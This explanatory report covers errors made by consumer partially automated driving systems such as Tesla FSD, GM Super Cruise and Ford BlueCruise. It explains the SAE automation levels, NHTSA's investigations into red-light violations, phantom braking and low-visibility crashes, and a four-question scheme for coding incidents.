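# Errors in consumer partially automated driving: how they are classified and reported, and what they show about driving without supervision

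## Who is driving: partial automation and its levels

Partial driving automation is a form of driver assistance in which a car steers and controls its own speed while a human driver watches the road, corrects the car's mistakes and remains responsible for it. Carmakers have built it into millions of vehicles, most of them privately owned. The best-known example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which can follow a route through city streets, while several rival systems work mainly on highways. All of these systems make mistakes, such as missing a red light, choosing the wrong lane or braking for no reason, but the driver usually corrects the mistake before it causes harm.

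To say who is driving a partially automated car, we have to divide driving into its parts. A driver detects things (a red light, a cyclist, a lane that ends), decides what to do about them, and controls the car through the wheel and the pedals. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), the engineering standard on the subject, divides the task slightly differently, into steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to objects and events. The task does not include choosing whether, when and where to travel. The US Department of Transportation and the United Nations have adopted SAE's scheme, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*.

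### The levels

SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the edition US regulators refer to, has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, but not both at once. From Level 2 upwards, the system handles both, and the levels differ in who watches the road and who must act when the system fails. SAE International's *Automated driving*, an early summary table, already had separate columns for these two responsibilities.

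| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system fails or reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (partial) | System | Driver, throughout | Driver, warned or not |
| 3 (conditional) | System | System | Driver, on request |
| 4 (high) | System | System | System, by reaching a safe state |

Level 5 is Level 4 without restrictions on where and when. Levels 3 to 5 together go by the name of automated driving systems.

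Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces SAE's list of roles, which sets out how a Level 3 system hands control back to the human. The system checks whether it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for or whether one of its parts has failed. If so, it issues a request to intervene early enough for the human to respond, and switches itself off only after an appropriate interval. The human may look away until the request comes. At Level 2, the system may sound a warning, but the driver has to notice the problem even without one. Hardly any private buyers have anything higher than Level 2. In spring 2026, Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* named Mercedes's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 feature for certain roads in California and Nevada, as the one exception.

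The levels describe how driving duties are divided between the driver and the system, not how well the system drives. In *Article 39*, a dossier compiled to win approval for FSD in Europe, Tesla argues that FSD is Level 2 because Tesla designed it for a driver who supervises and who completes the work of detecting and responding, however much of that work the software can do. That seems a correct reading of the standard. It implies that a maker could in principle turn a Level 2 feature into a Level 4 one without changing the code, by releasing the driver from duty, provided that the code could also bring the car to a safe stop unaided. The reclassified feature would not necessarily be safe.

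A level also means little without the feature's operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives as examples one feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighborhood in good weather. Two features could share a level and have little else in common. The level also applies to the feature rather than the car, since the driver can always switch the feature off or take the car where it does not work.

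### The people around the system

An intervention is any act by which a human takes over from the system or overrides it. A Tesla driver can intervene by braking, by steering, or on some models with the gear stalk or a scroll wheel, according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. Intervention counts are popular evidence of how well a system drives. In *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026), Tesla celebrates an owner, David Moss, who drove more than 2,700 miles from California to South Carolina with none. Such counts need some care because they measure what the human did, which may not match the car's errors. A driver may brake out of nerves when the car has made no error, or let a clumsy lane change pass without intervening.

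A safety monitor is a company employee who sits in the car during testing or early service to stop or correct it. GM (2026), for instance, planned to put more than 200 development vehicles into live traffic, each with a trained test driver ready to take control. To a bystander, this looks just like an owner supervising a Level 2 system. But the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which collects crash reports, investigates defects and oversees recalls, puts the two in different classes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report certain crashes, counts a prototype of an automated driving system as an automated driving system even with a safety operator aboard. The classification depends on what the company intends the finished product to do.

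CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) describes two jobs done by remote operators, who work outside the car. In remote assistance, a person tells a stuck vehicle where it may go, and the system keeps driving. In remote driving, a person takes over the whole driving task, so a car with nobody in it may still have a human driver, and SAE does not regard this as automated driving.

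### The systems on sale

Tesla has sold two Level 2 systems, Autopilot and FSD. The Verge describes Autopilot as the less capable one, which owners use mainly on highways. FSD works on any type of road, including residential and city streets. It stops for traffic lights, turns at intersections, drives through roundabouts and changes lanes without being prompted. Eight cameras observe the surroundings, GPS and motion sensors help locate the car, and a cabin camera and a steering-wheel force sensor monitor the driver. Tesla's rules on whether drivers must hold the wheel are less clear-cut than GM's or Ford's. In its European application, Tesla asks for permission to omit reminders to hold the wheel, on highways and elsewhere, as long as the car can monitor the driver visually. The company has agreed to rename the product Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, according to The Standard's *Musk's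 Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* (2026).

At the end of September 2026, Tesla counted 1.74 million customers with paid access to FSD. Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026) calls them subscriptions, but according to Gazzetta's *Το 75% των νέων αγοραστών Tesla στη Βόρεια Αμερική επιλέγει το FSD*, the figure also includes outright purchases and excludes free trials. The number of people who sometimes drive with FSD must therefore be higher.

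The counter on Tesla's safety page passed 10 billion FSD miles in spring 2026, and by late April the fleet was adding roughly 29 million a day, about twice the January pace, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles* (2026), a vendor's blog post that relays messages from X, puts the total at 14 billion on August 27. The source is weak, but the total is about what the April pace would produce if it rose a little. By comparison, Tesla estimates that its US owners drive over 30 billion miles a year by hand.

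The share of these miles driven in cities matters because that is where the traffic lights and pedestrians are. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Hits 13 Billion Miles as User Base Reaches 1.5 Million* (2026) relays that 5 billion of the first 13 billion miles were urban, or 38%. Tesla's European dossier gives nearly 2 billion miles for 2025, with over 700 million of them off the highway in North America, or about 35%. The two shares roughly agree, although "urban" and "off the highway" do not mean quite the same.

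General Motors took a narrower approach with Super Cruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. According to *Ars Technica*'s *A billion miles in less than a decade* (2026), when the system debuted in 2017 it worked only on restricted-access highways that GM had already scanned with lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and an infrared camera tracked the driver's gaze. The lidar is on the mapping vehicles; a customer's car works out which lane it is in by comparing the map with what its own sensors detect. GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026) adds that the system now also covers some mapped secondary roads with clear lane markings, and reports a fleet of nearly 750,000 vehicles and a total of over a billion miles driven. Customers drove almost half of those miles in the year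 to April 2026.

Ford's BlueCruise also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways, provided they watch the road. It uses radars and cameras, and it confirms that the lane markings are visible and the driver is looking ahead before allowing hands-free driving, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. It works only on prequalified stretches of divided highway, which total over 130,000 miles in North America, and Ford warns that it may stop working even there in a construction zone or on a sharp curve. Ford's Russ Mixon reports 1.22 million equipped vehicles worldwide and more than 600 million miles (Mixon (2026), in *BlueCruise Usage Skyrockets 88% as F-150 Drivers Lead the Hands-Free Charge*).

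The average speeds in the two companies' usage figures suggest that people use these systems mainly on open highways. GM reports nearly half a billion miles in 7.1 million hours over twelve months, an average of just under 70 miles an hour. Ford's figures for its F-150 pickup, 118 million miles in 1.6 million hours, give an average of about 74. A Super Cruise mile is therefore quite different from an FSD mile, and we can learn very little about which system errs more by comparing totals across makers.

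Chinese companies sell the systems most similar to FSD. Xpeng, Li Auto and Huawei (which supplies several car brands) all offer city navigation assistants that follow a route through urban traffic, handling traffic lights and turns, while the driver supervises with hands on the wheel. Many of these cars have lidar as well as cameras, but some newer designs omit lidar.

### One missed red light

Suppose that the same software, in three identical cars, fails to detect a red light at the same junction. This is a realistic case.

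In the first car, an owner is supervising a Level 2 system. If she sees the red light and brakes, the system switches off. The maker's telemetry may record this, but NHTSA receives no report because its order covers only crashes. If she is looking at her phone, the car runs the light, and there is still no public record if the junction is empty. Even a collision may go unreported, because for a Level 2 car the order applies only when someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car is hit. The maker also has to learn of the crash, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* cautions that it may not when the car is privately owned, unless the owner gets in touch.

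The second car has a safety monitor, who brakes at the same moment. But this person is at work, and the company can log the event, pull the scene from the car's data and replay it with altered software to learn what would have happened. If the monitor had braked too late and the car had crashed, the stricter reporting rules for automated driving systems would have applied. Those rules cover even crashes with no injury if the company expects the property damage to exceed $1,000.

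The third car is a taxi with nobody at the wheel. A remote operator may be on duty, but the system has not detected the red light, so it does not request help and the taxi drives through. Whether it crashes depends on what traffic is coming and if those drivers, or the taxi's emergency braking, react in time. Bystanders may film it, and if there is a collision, a crumpled wing may be enough for a report to NHTSA.

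The software was equally wrong each time. Anyone who counted only crashes would have found nothing amiss in the first two cars.

Companies' plans for unsupervised driving depend on what a good record with a supervisor shows about the system alone. In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said safe unsupervised operation would require data from 10 billion miles of FSD driving, according to Electrek. The fleet has passed that mark, and Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the company now promises unsupervised FSD in customers' cars next year. GM likewise presents its billion hands-free miles as groundwork for a system that lets drivers look away, due in 2028. Experience without a driver is much more limited. Tesla's taxis had covered nearly 3.2 million driverless kilometres, or about 2 million miles, by the end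 of September, according to 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*.

In its European dossier, Tesla credits FSD's low collision rates to an "integrated safety approach" that combines the software with driver monitoring, driver education and the driver's ability to take over, and it objects to judging the product by its maneuvers alone. That is reasonable for a supervised product, but it means the collision rates reflect the software and the driver together. If drivers catch half of the errors that would otherwise end in a crash, removing the drivers doubles the crashes from those errors, whereas if they catch 99 in 100, removing them multiplies those crashes by a hundred. A fleet could have the same supervised crash rate in either case.

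## Classifying errors in how the car drives

To find out whether drivers catch half of a system's dangerous errors or 99 in 100, we would need a list of those errors, including the ones that came to nothing, with a note of how each one ended. Nobody publishes such a list. The public has owner complaints, police reports, videos and company crash filings, which are hard to add up because the people who wrote them recorded different things. It helps to ask the same four questions about every event:

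1. What did the car do wrong?
2. Which stage of the driving probably failed?
3. Did the system announce the problem?
4. Who or what ended the event?

The answer to the first question should be something a traffic officer could have written down, such as "entered the junction on red" or "braked with nothing ahead". It can also be "nothing", because the human sometimes causes the problem.

Driving errors can also be classified by which of three stages they occur in. Detection means finding and identifying the things around the car. Prediction and planning means predicting what other road users will do and choosing a path and speed. Control means carrying out that choice with the steering, motor and brakes. For example, a car may run a red light because it mistook red for green or used the signal for the next lane (detection), because it identified the signal correctly but planned a path through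 it anyway (planning), or because it braked but slid on a wet road (control).

The car can announce an error with a chime, a message on the screen or a demand to take over. An error it does not announce is a silent failure, which the driver has to notice unaided.

The event may end when the driver brakes, the system corrects itself, another road user swerves, or there is a crash. Often none of these happens, and the trip continues. If the driver steps in, we don't know what would have happened otherwise.

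This scheme is close to what the US regulator asks for when it investigates a crash, though it is not an industry standard. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) requires Tesla to supply a timeline for each crash under investigation, starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. Tesla must state what the system perceived and whether that was correct, what the car planned to do, what alerts it gave, and how the driver steered, braked or accelerated.

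### Why outsiders can rarely name the stage

A dashcam video usually shows what the car did, but seldom why. In March 2026, a Tesla Model Y in Batavia, Illinois, turned left and collided with a pickup truck that was going straight. A passenger in the Tesla died. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* reports that Tesla's own filing recorded driver assistance as engaged. The car may have failed to detect the pickup, it may have detected it but estimated its speed wrongly, or the driver may have pressed a pedal, and all three would look much the same from outside the car.

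The car's screen can sometimes help identify which stage failed, because it shows the traffic lights that the system has recognized. If it shows a green light where the real one is red, the error was probably in detection. This isn't proof, since the display and the car's plan may disagree, and NHTSA asks Tesla about such conflicts. In some newer designs, a single neural network turns camera images into driving commands, so even the engineers may struggle to tell which stage failed.

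Tesla's logs could settle many of these cases, but the public rarely sees them. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), a memo from a separate investigation into reduced visibility, records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire response, so there is no public version. Land Line counted 55 documents in that investigation's file and found that nearly all were fully redacted or contained requests for redaction. Key fields are also blacked out in 99.9% of Tesla's crash reports, according to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson were still asking, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, what anyone can learn from such records.

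Occasionally the regulator itself identifies the stage at which an error occurred. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, from CarComplaints.com, reports that NHTSA knows of detection failures in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Coding incidents is slow even with the logs. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla told the regulator in January 2026 that keyword searches for traffic violations had returned large numbers of unrelated items, and that its staff still had 8,313 records to read by hand, at about 300 a day. Tesla expected to process about 10 relevant incidents a week once its staff had found them. It was asking for more time, so it had a reason to describe the job as laborious, but the estimate isn't implausible for work that involves video, vehicle data and a written assessment of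 each event.

### Red lights and wrong-way driving: PE25012

The best public evidence on traffic violations comes from NHTSA investigation PE25012, opened on October 7, 2025. It covers every Tesla that has had FSD (Supervised) or its predecessor, FSD (Beta), an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. NHTSA's opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. Ten of the incidents injured a total of 23 people, and none caused a death.

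| Violation | Owner complaints | Company crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lights | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Opposing lanes and wrong-way turns | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong lane at an intersection | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The entries add up to 58 only by coincidence. NHTSA warns that some complaints describe more than one kind of violation, and the 11 company reports it lists appear 12 times across these categories.

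The figure of one crash for every four violations also overstates how often violations lead to crashes, because companies have to report only crashes. Only 3 of the 44 owner complaints involved a crash, and even that share may be too high, since owners presumably wrote in because something had alarmed them.

In all six red-light crashes that companies reported, the Tesla drove into the intersection against the signal and collided with other vehicles. Four of the crashes caused injuries. At least some of the cars appear to have stopped completely before entering. A car that stops for a red light has presumably detected it, so the error must have occurred at a later stage, perhaps when the signal for another lane turned green. This is a guess, because the public documents don't show at which stage the error occurred.

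Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA looked into them with the Maryland Transportation Authority and the State Police, and thought they showed that the problem may be repeatable. The agency understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem at that intersection. An error that recurs in one place is probably caused by something there, such as an oddly mounted signal or a mistake in the map, which makes it easier to fix. We don't know how many other intersections share the feature but see too few Teslas for anyone to notice the error.

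The second group includes incidents in which cars entered opposing lanes during or after a turn, crossed double yellow lines while going straight, or tried to turn onto a road past wrong-way signs. In the third group, cars went straight from turn-only lanes or turned from through lanes. In both groups, owners complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do, which would make these silent failures.

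NHTSA asks whether FSD breaks traffic law, and also whether the driver had any warning or enough time to respond. The second question matters because Tesla could respond to evidence of violations by saying that the driver of a Level 2 car should have stepped in. The agency is concerned that some of the car's actions may "forestall the driver's supervision".

By December 3, 2025, NHTSA's count had risen to 80, made up of 62 complaints, 14 company crash reports and 4 media reports. News coverage of the investigation may have prompted more people to complain, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that FSD had got worse in eight weeks.

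On the same day, the agency asked Tesla for its monthly miles with FSD engaged and not engaged, every complaint and lawsuit, and, for each crash, Tesla's view of whether an attentive driver could have intervened. The answers were due on January 19, 2026. Tesla replied that it was already working on two other large requests, and NHTSA moved nearly all the deadlines to February 23. In a February 20 memo, NHTSA extended the deadline for vehicle data and video to March 9. It gave Tesla until April 13 to answer about its tests and software changes in a March 4 memo, which also limited that answer to FSD (Supervised). A March 20 memo set deadlines as late as April 17 for the crash timelines and narratives.

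The agency does not appear to have upgraded or closed the investigation since then. La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (October 2026) still listed the review of red-light and wrong-lane incidents among the regulatory questions facing Tesla.

### Stop signs, rail crossings and school buses

A missed stop sign is like a missed red light, except that a sign never changes, so the system has less to interpret. On July 6, 2025, a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and struck a Honda Civic that was turning left. The Civic's driver died, and the four people in the Tesla went to hospital. New Jersey State Police described the failure to stop, and Electrek later matched the crash to a filing in which Tesla recorded driver assistance as engaged. PE25012's opening count can't have included this crash, since it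 lists no deaths. One possible reason is that the car was running Autopilot, which PE25012 does not cover.

PE25012 covers rail crossings because the regulator expected trouble there. The opening document mentions them only as another place where violations might occur. By December, violations of signals, signs and markings at rail crossings had become part of the official definition of the alleged defect, and Tesla had to mark every incident that happened at one. Senators including Richard Blumenthal had urged NHTSA in September 2025 to investigate because near-collisions were increasing, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), which reposts a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. NHTSA's opening and December documents don't count rail-crossing incidents separately, so beyond the senators' concern, we have little evidence of how often the error occurs.

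Evidence about school buses is even thinner. A car must stop for a bus that has its stop arm out and its red lights flashing, even away from a junction, so a system that handles ordinary traffic lights well could still get this wrong. The violations that NHTSA names in PE25012 don't include passing a stopped school bus, although the agency can consider other kinds. The nearest recent case is about Tesla's driverless taxis. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition alleging four incidents of speeding, none of them a crash. The lack of evidence about consumer cars doesn't show that they handle school buses well, because nobody has published a count of these violations.

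### Stopped vehicles and emergency scenes

Driver-assistance systems have a history of hitting stationary objects. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021 after counting 11 crashes since 2018 in which Teslas on Autopilot or cruise control hit vehicles at emergency scenes. First responders had marked these scenes with flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one, according to an Associated Press report that InsideEVs quoted.

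Those figures are old, and they describe Autopilot and cruise control rather than today's FSD. InsideEVs also pointed out that people initially blamed Autopilot for nearly every Tesla crash, but that in many cases it turned out to have been off or not at fault. Still, emergency scenes deserve their own category because a vehicle is stopped where traffic normally moves, often at an angle and at night, with lights that may dazzle a camera.

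### Braking for nothing

The opposite mistake is braking for an obstacle that isn't there, which owners call phantom braking. NHTSA opened an investigation of it, PE22002, on February 16, 2022. The investigation covered braking with Autopilot, FSD or adaptive cruise control alone in use, in 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. It excluded automatic emergency braking, a separate function that sounds a collision warning and works whether or not those systems are in use.

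Drivers typically complained that the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead. Many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about a third of a g, which is brisk braking and unpleasant for anyone close behind, but well short of an emergency stop.

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports that the agency closed the case on June 29, 2026, without requiring anything of Tesla. Owners had sent the agency 1,182 complaints, and Tesla's files contained 25,731 reports. NHTSA identified no collisions. The cars had stayed in their lanes and had not slowed enough for the vehicle behind to hit them. Complaints had also fallen, from 45 incidents in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency concluded that the demonstrated hazard was low, but said that closing the case did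 not mean it had ruled out a safety defect.

Tesla had nearly 22 reports for every one that reached the regulator. Public complaints evidently cover a small part of what owners notice, even when the error is startling and the investigation is well known. Complaints also rose and fell with publicity. NHTSA observed that they coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage.

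The public document gives more detail about the cause than usual. Some of the behavior in Tesla's data coincided with its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This suggests an error in detection, since radar could have confirmed that a shadow was not an object. Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the problem. They may well have worked, although some owners may have got used to the braking or stopped reporting it. The investigation, PE22002, covered only two model years, so it could not have counted a December 2025 complaint about a much newer car. That complaint, copied in CarComplaintData's *2026 TESLA MODEL Y Forward Collision Avoidance Problems*, is a single unverified account of repeated braking for no reason on the same stretches of highway each time.

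Applying the result to driverless cars raises a more serious problem. Drivers typically ended these events by pressing the accelerator, and the cars did not come to a complete stop. NHTSA's finding of no collisions therefore applies to cars with a human present to cut the braking short. The software might have recovered almost as fast by itself, but the closing document doesn't say how many times it did.

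### Two stops on the freeway

In October 2025, two Teslas came to a complete stop in live freeway lanes, and other vehicles hit them from behind. Both drivers died.

The first crash happened on Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida, at about 9:25 p.m. on October 6. According to WKMG ClickOrlando's *Deltona man killed when big rig strikes Tesla stopped on I-4* (2025), a semitrailer hit a 2020 Model 3 stopped in the center lane, though the truck driver tried to avoid it. The impact pushed the car into a second truck. The Florida Highway Patrol did not know why the car had stopped. The other crash happened in Mesa, Arizona, at 3 a.m. on October 31, when a Ford F-350 pickup hit a stationary Tesla sedan, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes*.

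Electrek matched the Florida crash to one of Tesla's filings by city, model, month and time of day. In the filing, Tesla listed its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as zero. It blacked out the narrative, the software version and whether the road was within the system's operating domain. According to The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Electrek found the same status and speed for the Arizona crash.

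The two crashes do not clearly fit phantom braking, though Electrek calls it the obvious candidate. The cars in PE22002 typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph and carried on. A car that goes from highway speed to a stop and stays there has either done something else or braked in the same way for much longer without the driver pressing the accelerator. Electrek also mentions the possibility that the driver had a medical emergency while the system held the car. TechRadar adds that either driver may have fallen asleep, in which case the system may have stopped the car because nobody was responding.

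The public record doesn't establish which of these happened. The Florida crash, at least, doesn't contradict NHTSA's count of zero collisions, because the car was a 2020 Model 3 and PE22002 didn't cover cars that old.

### Leaving the lane or the road

Some of the worst crashes happen when a car drifts out of its lane or off the road, and it is often hard to tell whether the system or the driver was steering. Mondal (2025), in *Tesla Model S lawsuit filed after fatal crash in New Jersey*, describes a suit over a September 2024 crash that killed three members of a family. The plaintiffs allege that design defects let the car leave its lane and that it failed to brake. The car had Autopilot and FSD, but that does not show that either was in use.

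The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, has examined a case with better data. On June 19, 2026, a Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports the preliminary findings that the driver had engaged FSD and that data from the car indicate the driver manually overrode it before the crash. According to Electrek, Tesla says the driver floored the accelerator and reached 73 mph. The driver may also have overridden the software in a crash a month earlier in Clute, Texas, in which a Model 3 was traveling at 104 mph with driver assistance reportedly engaged. Electrek says that driver may have fallen ill and pressed the accelerator, which would have taken the car past any speed the software would choose.

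AI Analytics' *2022 TESLA MODEL 3* (2025) reproduces an owner's complaint that FSD changed lanes in heavy rain near Daytona Beach, Florida, into a lane with standing water, and that the car immediately slid out of control at 65 mph. Four people were hurt. If the account is right, the system may have failed to detect the water, or planned too high a speed for the weather. Once the tires lost their grip, neither the software nor the driver could do much to regain control.

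### How long the driver has

The time these errors leave a supervisor to respond ranges from plenty to almost none. We can estimate it with simple arithmetic and rough assumptions about how cars brake.

Suppose a car approaches a red light at 45 mph. To stop comfortably, at 0.3 g (three-tenths of the force of gravity), it has to start braking about 225 feet before the line. Braking hard, at 0.7 g, it needs a little under 100 feet. A driver who waits to see whether the car will slow down therefore has about 130 feet, or two seconds at 45 mph, to notice that it isn't slowing and get the brakes on. An alert driver can do this, but one who gives the car an extra second to start braking has used half the time. A person driving by hand doesn't have this problem, because they know whether they intend to stop.

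The same applies to stop signs and rail crossings, usually at lower speeds. At a rail crossing, the driver has less room to react late because a train can't swerve or stop in time. For a stationary vehicle on a highway, the same calculation at 70 mph gives about three seconds, if the driver can see the vehicle from far enough away.

A driver can more easily stop a car in time when it sets off from a standstill against a red light. If the car accelerates at 0.2 g and the driver brakes after two seconds, it travels about 17 feet before stopping. That is usually too short a distance to reach the cross traffic, but the car may enter the crosswalk. But drivers tend to look away from the road when the car is standing still, which makes the error harder to notice.

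Sudden steering leaves the driver the least time to react. A 6-foot-wide car in the middle of a 12-foot lane has 3 feet to spare on each side, so if it moves sideways at 3 feet per second, an ordinary pace for a lane change, it crosses the line after one second. On a two-lane road where both cars are doing 45 mph, an oncoming car 260 feet away reaches it in two seconds. These times are consistent with NHTSA's observation that some of the moves into opposing lanes appeared to give the driver little notice or opportunity to intervene.

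The driver can easily end unneeded braking by pressing the accelerator, but the car may lose most of its speed before the driver reaches the pedal, so safety depends largely on the driver behind. Using the wrong lane at an intersection is probably the easiest error on the list to recover from, as long as traffic is light and the car signals early. All of these estimates assume that the driver is watching, but drivers often aren't.

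### Three reports, coded

The table applies the four questions to three of the crashes described above.

| Question | New Jersey stop sign, July 2025 | House in Katy, Texas, June 2026 | Interstate 4, Florida, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the car do wrong? | Failed to stop at the sign | Left the road, perhaps on the driver's command | Stopped in a live lane |
| Which stage failed? | Unknown | Perhaps none | Unknown, perhaps none |
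| Did the system announce it? | Unknown | Not settled | Unknown |
| What ended the event? | Collision with a Honda Civic | Collision with a house | A truck hit the car |

The New Jersey crash is the simplest of the three. The police described the error without Tesla's help, so the first answer is well supported. For the second answer, the system may have missed the sign, or recognized it and failed to act on it. The driver may also have pressed the accelerator.

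The recovered data change how the Katy crash is coded. If the NTSB's preliminary account is correct, the driver had overridden the system, and the crash may not belong in a count of software errors. A coder who had only photographs and a report that FSD was "engaged" would have recorded it as a road departure by FSD. The crash would still belong in a study of how people use the product, because supervised driving includes the mistakes drivers make while supervising, such as pressing the wrong pedal.

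The Florida crash is the ambiguous case, so its coding should keep two versions. If the car braked for something that wasn't there, detection failed, probably without an alert, and the driver did not correct the error. If the driver was unconscious or asleep, the system may have sounded its alerts, got no response and stopped the car as designed. The error would then be in the design, because it left the car in a traffic lane instead of moving it to the shoulder. A record of the alerts and the driver's inputs in the minute before the car stopped would probably be enough to determine which version is correct.

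The choice matters for a car with nobody supervising. Software that brakes to a halt for an obstacle that isn't there would do the same in a driverless taxi, where nobody could press the accelerator to override it. A driverless car would not stop because its driver had collapsed, but if it had to stop for another reason, it would still need somewhere safer than the center lane.

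## Classifying failures of warning and of supervision

After any error by a Level 2 system, it can be unclear, as it was after the Interstate 4 crash, whether the car sounded an alert and whether the driver was awake to hear it. A driver can usually prevent a crash if the car warns them early enough, or if they are watching the road and see the problem themselves, so a serious crash often means that both the warning and the supervision failed.

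A warning fails if the system does not detect that it has reached its limits, detects it too late, or issues an alert that the driver misses. Supervision fails in more ways. The driver may be asleep, drunk or looking at a phone, may be watching but expect the car to brake, or may not realize that part of the system has switched off. Coding warning failures and supervision failures separately is useful because they need different remedies. For example, making a chime louder does not help if the software never triggers it.

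### Poor visibility: PE24031 and EA26002

This case goes back to Tesla's mid-2021 switch to cameras alone. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk as saying that the cameras had become so good that radar only added noise. He also argued that because people drive with eyes and brains, a general solution must rely on cameras and neural networks.

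Cameras perform badly when the sun shines into the lens, or when fog or dust hides the road. As part of the switch, Tesla wrote software to detect when this was happening and warn the driver, and sent it to new and existing cars. NHTSA calls the software the degradation detection system.

On November 28, 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian in reduced visibility. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. The timing suggests that the report and the update are connected, but NHTSA gives only the dates.

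In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24031, into 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. On March 18, 2026, the agency closed PE24031 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which it estimates covers 3,203,754 vehicles. The increase is at least partly due to the inclusion of later model years. By then, NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, and Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the agency was examining six more.

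NHTSA also changed its description of the alleged defect, citing a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility in 2024 and, by 2026, a failure to detect that the system was impaired and warn the driver. The later description puts more emphasis on what the driver knows, since a Level 2 system that cannot drive in fog may still be reasonably safe if the driver learns of this limitation in time.

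According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first investigation, the software that should have warned drivers about poor visibility failed in the crashes it reviewed. It either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. FSD also missed a vehicle in its path, so these crashes combine two errors.

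In fog, an alert that arrives only when an obstacle appears is of little use. At 60 mph, a car needs about 170 feet to stop under hard braking, so a driver who can see 250 feet ahead has less than a second to react. An alert when the car enters the fog gives the driver time to slow down.

NHTSA listed no owner complaints when it opened EA26002, although they make up most of the evidence on red lights in PE25012. One likely reason is that drivers notice when their car runs a red light but may never find out that glare blinded the cameras for ten seconds on an empty road. Some crashes are probably missing too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling kept it from identifying these crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

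#### Three of the nine crashes

Tesla concluded that its update, had it been installed at the time, may have affected three of the nine crashes. This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented them, since a slightly earlier alert would presumably also count as an effect. Tesla evidently did not expect the update to make a difference in the other six. The software might still have missed the glare or dust, or the alert might still have come too late.

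The three-out-of-nine figure, which Jalopnik calls a failing grade, does not measure how often the updated software works, because all nine events ended in crashes. If the software detected fog and the driver slowed down, nobody would have reported it. Tesla's own analysis still implies that the update would have made no difference in most of the known failures.

Tesla announced a second remedy on an earnings call in April 2025, a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Even if the claim is right, it covers only glare, while fog and dust obscure the road before the light reaches the camera.

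#### The July 2026 request

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated July 2, makes 24 requests of Tesla. Some divide a warning into stages. For each condition that makes FSD hand over control, Tesla must state how long the software takes to recognize the problem after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches off. When an alert comes too late, these intervals would show how much time each stage took.

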